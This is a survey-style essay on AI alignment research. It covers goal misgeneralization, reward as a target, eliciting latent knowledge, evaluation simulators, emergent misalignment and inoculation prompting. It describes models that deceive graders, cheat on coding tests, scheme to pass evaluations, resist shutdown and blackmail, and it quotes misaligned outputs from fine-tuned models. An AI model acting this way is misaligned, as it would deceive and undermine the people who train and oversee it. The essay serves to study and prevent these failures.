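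The objection is stronger in other cases. In all ten of Gopher's examples, the computer first replied with a question, so the rule "begin with a question" predicts Gopher's behaviour as well as any goal does. The CoinRun agent's run through the wall also looks more like a habit of going right than an attempt to get somewhere, even though the agent adapted its jumps and dodges to each new level. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimizers.

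Whether a system represents a goal matters most when something blocks the usual way of reaching that goal. A system that searches for plans can find another way, even one that never occurred in training, while a system with only habits cannot search for one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its objective more reliably when the situation changes. But habits can also do damage, as in the case of the agents that cut down all the trees.

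Researchers might still learn a lot from behaviour if they combine it with other evidence. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes using a language model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal processing to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a network's computations but usually does not become the network's goal. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has strengthened computations about trash and none about the button, so the robot has no particular motive to press it.

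Turner responds to the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by saying that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

Turner also asks why anyone would expect thoughts about reward to take hold, when nobody expects a robot trained in a blue room to start valuing blue walls. The comparison is weaker than he intends, because a robot trained only in blue rooms might well come to depend on the walls, just as a peach model came to rely on a cloth that nobody cared about. Reward also always accompanies success, and whether a network comes to rely on it should depend partly on whether the network can detect it.

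The experiments mostly support him. The agent that followed the wrong guide kept losing points even though it received its own reward as an input, so getting reward was evidently not its goal. In CoinRun, even the critic, which was trained to predict reward, gave high values to the wall instead of the coin.

Turner's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. It addresses methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly in response to reward, but not algorithms that compute the value of every state, since under the right conditions these provably find the behaviour with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs require more exploration than a real agent could survive. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent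 like PlaNet does choose its actions by predicted reward, though the prediction can be wrong. Turner also wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens if reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model. Such a model has read about rewards and AI systems that pursue them, so by his reasoning, training could strengthen computations about reward that it already has.

Turner concludes that developers should ask which computations their training builds instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize. On this view, a mismatch between reward and goal is an ordinary result of training. The concept of goal misgeneralization still applies, because Shah and colleagues' definition uses the scoring function only to establish which behaviour people wanted.

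If reward does not determine which goal a system learns, Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, goals that correlate more consistently with reward are more likely to be learned. They describe three ways a bad goal can correlate with reward. People giving feedback may repeatedly make the same mistake, such as rewarding convincing falsehoods, which favours the goal of being convincing. The system may come to pursue the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Or the goal may accompany success by accident or as a useful step, as keys did in the earlier example and as acquiring resources does in many real tasks.

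One can also compare possible motivations by how much reward each would earn, an approach that some researchers call *behavioral selection*. Suppose a programming model earns a reward for every test its code passes, and one of the tests contains an error. A model that wants to write correct code will fail this test. A model that wants to pass tests will pass it, as will one that wants reward, or a schemer that needs a good score to gain power later. So will a model with a mixture of narrower drives that each apply to one kind of task. Every faulty test favours these motivations over the intended one, while correct tests reward them all equally, however many there are.

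This kind of selection can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training. If the model never tries to satisfy the faulty test, the tendencies it acquired in pre-training may persist. Developers also select when they test finished models and retrain or discard those that cheat. This works against a model that cheats openly to get reward, but a schemer is more likely to pass because it has a reason to behave well in the tests.

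## Knowing what people mean and acting on it

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes had no way to find out what their trainers wanted. But a system that has read much of what people have written might correctly guess what the labellers of a set of photographs had in mind. Perhaps, then, a capable enough system will learn the concept that people intended.

### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build intelligent machines that love all humans. Relatively simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

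Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd. In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote that once people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any living person and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures.

The two men continued the argument by email. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether Yudkowsky was describing a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. He thought an unintelligent machine would be no threat, and it seemed contradictory to him that a machine could be intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human.

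Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would. Two photographs are different if any of their pixels differ, and a computer can check this by comparing them. Classifying them also requires knowing which differences matter, and the photographs do not contain that information. He illustrated this with two small data sets:

| | Contents |
|---|---|
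| Training examples labelled "yes" | 3 human smiles |
| Training examples labelled "no" | 6 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 1 car |
| Unlabelled examples that the machine meets later | 2 human smiles, 3 molecular smiley faces, 3 dogs, 3 cats, 2 boats, 3 galaxies, 2 nanofactories |

A classifier could answer "yes" only to the two human smiles in the later examples, or to the smiley faces as well. Both are consistent with the training labels. A superintelligence would certainly notice that a smiley face differs from a human smile, but it would also notice that two photographs of the same smiling person differ. The labels do not determine which of these differences should change the answer. They also fit the rule "any human face", which may be why Yudkowsky replaced the dogs with frowning faces when he published the example two years later.

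Yudkowsky also pointed out that if the Army had wanted to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, and had used the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to detect tanks would have failed. He added that a network the size of a planet would have made the original mistake too. But a larger network may have a different inductive bias, so his argument shows only that the photographs and labels would not have prevented the mistake.

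Yudkowsky argued that the smiley face seems obviously wrong to people because they judge it by what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. He calls such a category *unnatural*, meaning that its boundary depends on people's values, including some that they have never had to apply to it. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so that question would not affect how anyone labeled the pictures.

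### Rewarding agreement with people

Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on classifying things the same way, and agree well enough to know what others mean. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted that people disagree about some cases, but said there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

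By then Hibbard had already changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper, the machine's definition of happiness was no longer fixed. People's agreement would reinforce the definition, and happiness, as the machine currently defined it, would reinforce the machine's other behaviour. He made the change partly because people might one day be happier in other physical forms. A machine with a hard-wired idea of what humans look like might then modify itself, so he preferred to let it keep learning from the start.

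Yudkowsky saw no important difference, because the machine would also have to learn what counts as agreement. It might count molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. In his later essay, he imagined it mass-producing things that look like programmers and say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

Hibbard has the better argument on the original example, because a machine that accurately predicts how people classify things will predict that they would reject the smiley faces. But "what makes people happy" and "what people would agree makes them happy" are different concepts. They give different answers when people are mistaken, deceived, or unable to see what is going on, and in those cases rewarding agreement favours the second concept.

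Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so "more likely" was about the best anyone could promise. He also wrote that the learning algorithms needed for real intelligence were still unknown, which meant that neither man could test his position.

### What networks have learned since

Networks have since learned many concepts that once seemed out of reach. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky mocked the idea of teaching a machine chess by giving a neural network sequences of winning and losing moves. AlphaZero later learned to play better than any human, largely by training a network on games it played against itself, although it also searches ahead to choose a move.

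Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares learning human values to learning faces. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving just one thing people care about, such as avoiding boredom, out of an AI's goals might lead to a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out a value, but networks that learn from many examples rarely make such mistakes. She shows eight computer-generated faces that she did not select, all of them ordinary, and recalls only one failure, a face made of neon green goo. She thinks that if an AI learned her values as well as networks have learned faces, it might carry them out better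 than she does.

The AI's values would not have to match human values perfectly. People's values differ, and probably still would after long reflection, so an AI whose values were slightly off might be no worse than another person. Grace calls the distance between the AI's values and human values *d* and expects it to shrink with more data. She makes an exception for a mesa-optimizer that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real values could be almost anything.

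There are two objections to the comparison with faces. The first is that more data reduce *d* only if they include cases where the intended and learned values lead to different answers, as a ripe peach on light cloth did. The second is that a face generator produces typical faces, while a system that pursues a goal looks for whatever scores highest on its concept, as the flight assistant did when it booked the worst flight for Alice. Defenders of Grace's argument reply that she was discussing whether learned concepts leave out something important, and that these concepts usually do not. It is also unclear whether a safe AI needs a concept that would survive an unlimited search for extreme cases.

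Language models strengthened Grace's side of the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) separates two problems that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had written about. The first is specifying human values, which means obtaining a function that can judge outcomes about as well as a person can. The second is getting an AI to care about that function. Barnett argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to solving the first problem. It usually gave a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome was good, and it generally did what people meant, not just what they literally said. He concludes that MIRI should consider alignment easier than it once did, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

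### Whether the knowledge guides action

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks putting a concept into an AI's predictions is easy compared with putting it into the AI's preferences. A 2017 MIRI document that Barnett quotes compares this to people learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. They understand the process that shaped them but don't adopt its goal, so they don't suddenly object to contraceptives.

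In the same discussion, another participant compared consulting GPT-4 with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The phone call also gives access to human moral judgement, but nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model inside the AI could use everything the AI knows.

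Several people also asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. The question is fair, because we would expect good answers in either case. Barnett returns to it in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well, as training often does. He adds that this would not guarantee the same result for AIs smarter than humans.

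Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares draw the opposite conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement, they explain why training can instil other aims by imagining an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, or most likely a mixture of these. Each preference would lead it to paint the barn. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* adds that the danger is an AI that steers towards something people find strange and pointless, even if their requests were sensible and it did not resent them.

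The supplement *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* acknowledges that today's AIs are helpful to most users most of the time, but says that a real wish to help would look the same in ordinary use as a set of odd drives that usually coincide with helping. Only edge cases can distinguish the two, and the supplement lists worrying ones, including Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. Edge cases are the right kind of evidence to look for, but if strange behaviour in an unusual situation is a sign of alien drives, then decent behaviour in an equally unusual situation is a sign against them.

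An AI's motives might also be strange without being dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay whose author was about to join Anthropic, discusses the comparison of AIs with aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The author is more optimistic than they are that relying on AIs with strange motives could work, but is alarmed that anyone might have to try. If developers try it with early generations of AI, the author wants them to move quickly to a different approach.

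One comment on Barnett's post frames the disagreement more precisely. A capable model already has concepts for almost everything in its training data, so what matters is how simple each possible goal is given those concepts. A model that has read enough to understand kindness does not have to build that concept during fine-tuning, only to connect its behaviour to it. But the same model has also read about exams, product reviews and flattery, so it has a concept of what people approve of as well. Greater knowledge therefore makes both the intended concept and some of its proxies easier to learn, including telling graders what they want to hear, which a network cannot learn without a concept of a grader.

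### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this concern into a research problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each of many sequences of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI would have to represent the tampering somehow, so it would have information that its owners lack. The problem is to train it to report such information.

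An obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, called the *reporter*, and train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. A weaker AI could operate the vault in these cases, so that people could easily spot any tampering. The hope is that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and reports that. On the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Once the tampering is good enough to deceive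 people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

More cameras would make people harder to deceive, and Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors. But they do not want to depend on sensors, because a sufficiently advanced AI might find ways around any number of them, and because needing ever more sensors to protect against one's own AI is a dangerous position.

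They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the AI has to work out what is happening anyway. But they write that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", and for their purposes this is enough to reject the method. They treat the research as a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for any consistent story in which it fails. A single such story defeats the method, however improbable it is, so the result is not an estimate of how often real systems would turn out this way.

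### When the grader makes predictable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) described the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a model an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer that its evaluator, either a person or an automatic process, believes to be true. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who cannot detect subtle faults.

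To see how this affects training, suppose 20 out of 1,000 pieces of code contain timing bugs, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. The engineer always misses these bugs, but the model can detect them.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 pieces without bugs | works | works | works |
| 280 pieces with obvious bugs | faulty | faulty | faulty |
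| 20 pieces with timing bugs | works | faulty | works |

The honest model matches 980 of the 1,000 labels and the evaluation simulator matches all of them, so training that rewards matching the labels favours the simulator. Removing the 20 pieces with timing bugs leaves 980 labels that both models match, so the labels no longer favour either.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it is what the model considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. The two coincide for a system with enough capability and information to determine the truth. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to train such a system to be honest, if the evaluator knows which answers are true.

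Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can observe, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Random slips usually aren't learnable, because the model can't predict them and the true answer is still the most likely to match the label. Consistent blind spots can be learnable. Suppose the model is certain that a piece of code has a timing bug. If the engineer misses 40% of such bugs, "faulty" is the answer more likely to match the label, but if the engineer misses 60% of them, "works" is more likely to match.

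According to the theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every *robustly capable* system is dishonest, where robustly capable means giving the highest-scoring answers in every situation under consideration. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the score depends on matching the evaluator, so when the evaluator is mistaken, the highest-scoring answer repeats the mistake. The proof also requires that the answer affect only the score and that different situations call for different answers. The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions.

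This result is strong because it applies to every system that scores perfectly, but it applies only to those systems. In the example, a real network that stayed honest would still agree with 98% of the engineer's labels, and training might stop before the other 2% changed its general approach. The network could also memorise the 20 exceptions, or learn the narrow rule "ignore timing bugs", and be honest about everything else. A model that matches an engineer's known blind spots in training will therefore not necessarily reproduce all the engineer's other mistakes.

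### When the grader makes no mistakes in training

Removing every mistake from the training labels does not fully solve the problem, because the honest rule and the evaluation simulator then give identical answers. Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general result, Lemma 1, which applies to any training and not only to answering questions. It has three premises:

1. In every training situation, two goals call for exactly the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*.
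2. In some situation outside training, all the behaviour that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first, which is the one the training rewards.
3. The training procedure may return any system that is robustly capable in the training situations.

These premises imply that training may return a system that misgeneralises. A system that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere also behaves perfectly in training (first premise), so the procedure may return it (third premise). It will then do very badly in at least one new situation (second premise).

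Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to two goals: giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the answer that the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both goals lead to the same answers there, but they lead to different answers in any situation outside training where the evaluator is mistaken. A procedure that is *indifferent* between all the systems that do perfectly in training may therefore return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

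Theorem 5.1 is about every robustly capable system, but Theorem 5.2 proves only that an evaluation simulator is possible. It would hold whether training produced a simulator in nine runs out of ten or in one out of a billion. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that one cannot be certain the system is honest when the feedback depends only on behaviour and the procedure is indifferent.

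Economists have found ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve the problem of making an AI honest. The winner of the auction really receives the object, so each bidder has a reason to be honest in that auction. A deployed AI usually gets no reward for its answers, so its training has to make it honest even when honesty is no longer rewarded.

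Better evaluators would help more. For example, a tool that reveals timing bugs would let the engineer label them correctly, so the honest rule and the simulator would no longer differ on them. If an evaluator never made mistakes, the theorem would not apply. But Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

### Whether real training is indifferent

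Real training is not literally indifferent. The peach model, for example, came to rely on the cloth every time it started from zero. Theorem 5.2 would not apply to training that reliably produces honest systems rather than evaluation simulators.

Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent" more broadly than the word suggests. They call a procedure indifferent between two systems if it may return either one "for all the developers know". A procedure that always produced honest systems would still count as indifferent if its developers could not rule out the alternative. This definition makes the theorem widely applicable, but it also makes the premise close to the conclusion, because developers who cannot rule out an evaluation simulator cannot be certain of getting an honest system. To avoid that conclusion, they would need to know which of two equally successful systems their training would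 produce. Friedl and colleagues' one example of a procedure that is not indifferent is training that continues until a system reaches a required level of ability. That rules out incapable systems, but it does not distinguish an honest system from an equally capable simulator.

Training could favor either honest answers or simulation of the evaluator. A system that answers difficult questions honestly can use what it has already worked out, while an evaluation simulator also has to model the evaluator, which should make it harder to learn. But pre-training on human text already teaches a language model to predict what people will say, including when they are wrong. Honest reporting could also be the more complicated task if the AI's internal description of the world is very different from ours, because the AI would have to translate its concepts into ours.

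Attempts to create a preference for honesty have run into this second possibility. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses proposals for solving the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the AI's internal state changes, since a direct translator should react to facts that people cannot see. But a human simulator can also vary its answers, by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is too, so a bias towards simple and fast solutions would favour it.

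Some critics doubt the approach of asking which system would score highest. A comment on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that imperfect grading does not automatically produce a system that exploits the imperfections. On this view, which Turner shares, rewards strengthen whatever computations earned them, so a model that was honest when it earned its rewards becomes more honest, even if a simulator would have earned just as much. The comment is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but it does not explain why the model would have been honest in the first place. Predictable grading mistakes would also still reward dishonest answers whenever the model gave them.

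The theorems cover only feedback on a system's behaviour, so they don't apply to training that uses reliable readings of its internal beliefs. They also assume that the AI and the people asking the questions divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the translation problem. Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but they call for experiments on whether models that learn honesty from questions people can check remain honest on questions people cannot check.

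## What language models learn from narrow training

Gopher, the language model that produced the question "What's 6?", learned an unintended rule from ten examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning, however, changes a model's weights, so an unintended rule can affect every later conversation. Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of example and then tested them on unrelated questions. The models' behavior often changed in ways that the examples did not show.

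### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for code without mentioning security, and the sample answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or warning. For example, a function that was supposed to copy a file also gave every user of the computer permission to change the copy.

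On held-out coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An unmodified GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. It suggested a hitman to a user fed up with their husband and said that AIs should enslave humans. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

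Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests did not cause it either. Such a model helps with harmful requests but does not volunteer harmful advice, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused harmful requests. In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code, for instance for educational purposes. Similar misalignment did not appear.

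Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, and not just their content, because insecure code helps a teacher who asks for it but harms a user who doesn't know it is insecure. When the requests don't explain that the code is for teaching, the 6,000 answers fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user".

The effect also occurs when the training data contains no code. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction from the 14,927 resulting examples and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on them. The examples often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the format of a question resembled the training data. Training on sequences that GPT-4o generated with no instruction, or with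 an instruction to be helpful, caused almost no misalignment.

Format also affected the insecure-code models, which gave misaligned answers more often when asked to format their answers as Python code. This happened even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions. A developer who tested such a model only in normal conversation could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Betley and colleagues looked for a point in training when a model had learned the coding task but not the broader behaviour. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, every ten training steps. Models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while both groups were still improving at their coding tasks. Stopping training early would therefore not have been a simple way to teach the coding task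 without the misalignment.

The effect might depend on the safety training that companies give their chatbots, which could teach a model what a misaligned assistant is like. To check this, the researchers took a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained and fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. The models answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a small web program. The model trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers and the one trained on secure code did not, so the effect does not require safety training. The exact rates are less certain, because an answer such as a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned statement.

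Emergent misalignment is clearly an unintended result of training, but it is less clear that the model has learned an objective. Betley and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and does not seem to serve any one goal. The CoinRun agent consistently ran to the end of the level, whereas the insecure-code model answers most questions normally and gives harmful answers to others.

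### Old bird names and thousands of similar cases

In December 2025, Jan Betley and another group of co-authors reported a stranger case in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were living in the 19th century. The names are harmless. They fit the rule "use old names for birds", but they also fit the rule "write as someone in the 19th century would", and a model following the second rule would give a different answer when asked, for example, what year it is.

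Researchers had found only a few dozen data sets with such side effects, all by hand or by accident, so Ye and colleagues automated the search. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and talking like someone from the 19th century. Their programs wrote or selected sets of about 150 questions and answers and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each. The search found 6,575 sets that made the target behaviour more common but that other language models classified as ordinary training data. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

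The side effects usually carried over to other models. Of the data sets, 72% had a measurable effect on each of five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The share was 53% among data sets whose effects the language models had failed to predict.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the data and guess which of the eight behaviours it would cause. They analysed the answers of 21 participants, who spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each guess. Many data sets caused several behaviours, so a random guess was right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time and a version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. Part of the model's lead came from how often it answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the data sets caused. If only the behaviour the search had aimed for counts as correct, the participants scored 21%, the model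 57% and chance 12.5%.

These figures do not show how common such side effects are in practice, because the search discarded the data sets that didn't have them. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data again. But the participants' low scores are a problem for any developer who hopes to catch side effects by reading the training data.

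### Why a broad lesson can be easier than a narrow one

A small calculation shows how training on code can change a chatbot's answers to other questions. Suppose its score for giving a harmful answer is −6 + 3g + c when the user asks for code, and −6 + 3g otherwise. The weight g represents a general tendency to do harm, and c represents a tendency to do harm in code. The general tendency has an input of 3 instead of 1, which assumes that pre-training has already given the model a strong feature for it. Both weights start at zero, so the probability of a harmful answer starts at σ(−6), or about 0.2%.

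Fine-tuning on insecure code raises the score for code requests to 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of a harmful answer. Each step changes g three times as much as c, as with the cloth and the skin in the peach model, so g ends at 2.4 and c at 0.8. For all other questions, the score is now −6 + 7.2 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability. The narrow solution, with g = 0 and c = 8, fits the code examples equally well, but training that starts from zero does not reach it.

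Harmless answers to ordinary questions would have reduced g again. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study that mixed harmless examples into the training data. The broad effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

Real models seem to have a similar bias. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found general misalignment much easier to learn than the narrow kind, as measured by efficiency and stability. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), adds that the general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, and that different training runs produced the same internal representation of misalignment.

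Zhang and colleagues tried to find a different solution by varying the learning rate during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules and looked for runs that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better on other questions. The differences were small and shrank as the number of test answers grew. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the narrow data better were also more misaligned on other questions. They varied only the schedule in this search, so other methods might still reach a narrow solution.

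Researchers disagree about what broad lesson a model learns from narrow training. Pre-training on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and on one account, narrow training teaches it which character to play. Betley and colleagues cite a study that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then also became active on unrelated questions.

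In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning instead destabilises the character the model already had. They asked each model with emergent misalignment "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most could also no longer tell their own news summaries from another model's. An exception was GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which still identified itself correctly unless the researchers told it to respond in Python.

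In another of their experiments, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and design raised its average misalignment on four tests from 0.03 to 0.49. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, with little difference between financial advice, medical advice and general knowledge. This could mean that the first fine-tuning unsettled the model's character and any normal training steadies it, or that it brought out a toxic persona that any normal training weakens, so the result does not settle the dispute.

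### Inoculation prompting

The experiment in which users asked for insecure code suggests a way to control what a model learns from bad examples. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and omits that instruction after training. Suppose every solution in a coding data set cheats by returning exactly the values the tests check for. Fine-tuning on these solutions normally teaches a model to cheat. But if each prompt asks for code that only has to pass the given tests, the same solutions become examples of following an instruction. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that models trained this way still learned to solve coding problems but did not learn to cheat on the tests.

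According to Anthropic, the instruction already makes the model behave badly, so training changes the weights less. In the calculation above, suppose an instruction to write insecure code raises the score by 8. The score then starts at 2 instead of −6, and the error on the first example falls from almost 1 to 0.12. The first training step therefore changes g only about an eighth as much. Gradient starvation is useful here, because the instruction is the cue that leaves little error for the model to learn anything else from. In Anthropic's experiments, irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect.

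The wording also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model can discover how to cheat on its own. The Decoder, a news site, describes an Anthropic experiment in which models became least misaligned when researchers encouraged them to cheat and most misaligned when researchers warned them not to. A model that cheats after a warning is also practising disobedience. Anthropic uses the encouraging wording when training Claude, in case it fails to detect some cheating.

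One inoculation prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes tricks such as ending a program before the tests can run, and says that cheating is "considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The paper also reports that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents did not protect them from emergent misalignment.

Inoculation prompting gives incomplete protection, especially in reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that models trained on coding tasks with this technique still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the instruction they received in the test, though the results varied widely. The paper's own method reduced cheating to almost zero.

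The unwanted behaviour may also remain in the model, tied to the training prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that sentences structured like the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite. It also cites research that attributes part of the benefit of inoculation to using any fixed prompt in training, because the model then associates what it learns with that prompt. Testing the model without the prompt could therefore make it look safer than it is.

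Developers can combine inoculation with other methods or apply it earlier. Tagade and colleagues found that, on GPT-4.1, mixing the model's descriptions of itself into the training data worked better than inoculation alone, and combining the two worked best. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a stage before fine-tuning. Misalignment outside the training domain fell from 0.41 to 0.17, about as low as with inoculation prompting, but inoculation prompting worked better within the domain.

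### Training that selects between two policies

In the experiments so far, training gave models a new kind of behaviour or strengthened a latent one, but it can also select among complete patterns of behaviour that a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They made two sets of easy multiple-choice science questions that differed only in the label before each question, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B".

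They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, on 1,500 sample answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly on set A and refuses on set B, while Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, and its accuracy was 0.40 on both sets.

In the second stage, Barzdukas and colleagues used reinforcement learning on set A alone and rewarded correct answers, whichever name the model used. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on set A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on set B. When they trained it on set B instead, it came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on set A collapsed. The model kept the ability to answer the questions, since it still answered the same ones under the other label.

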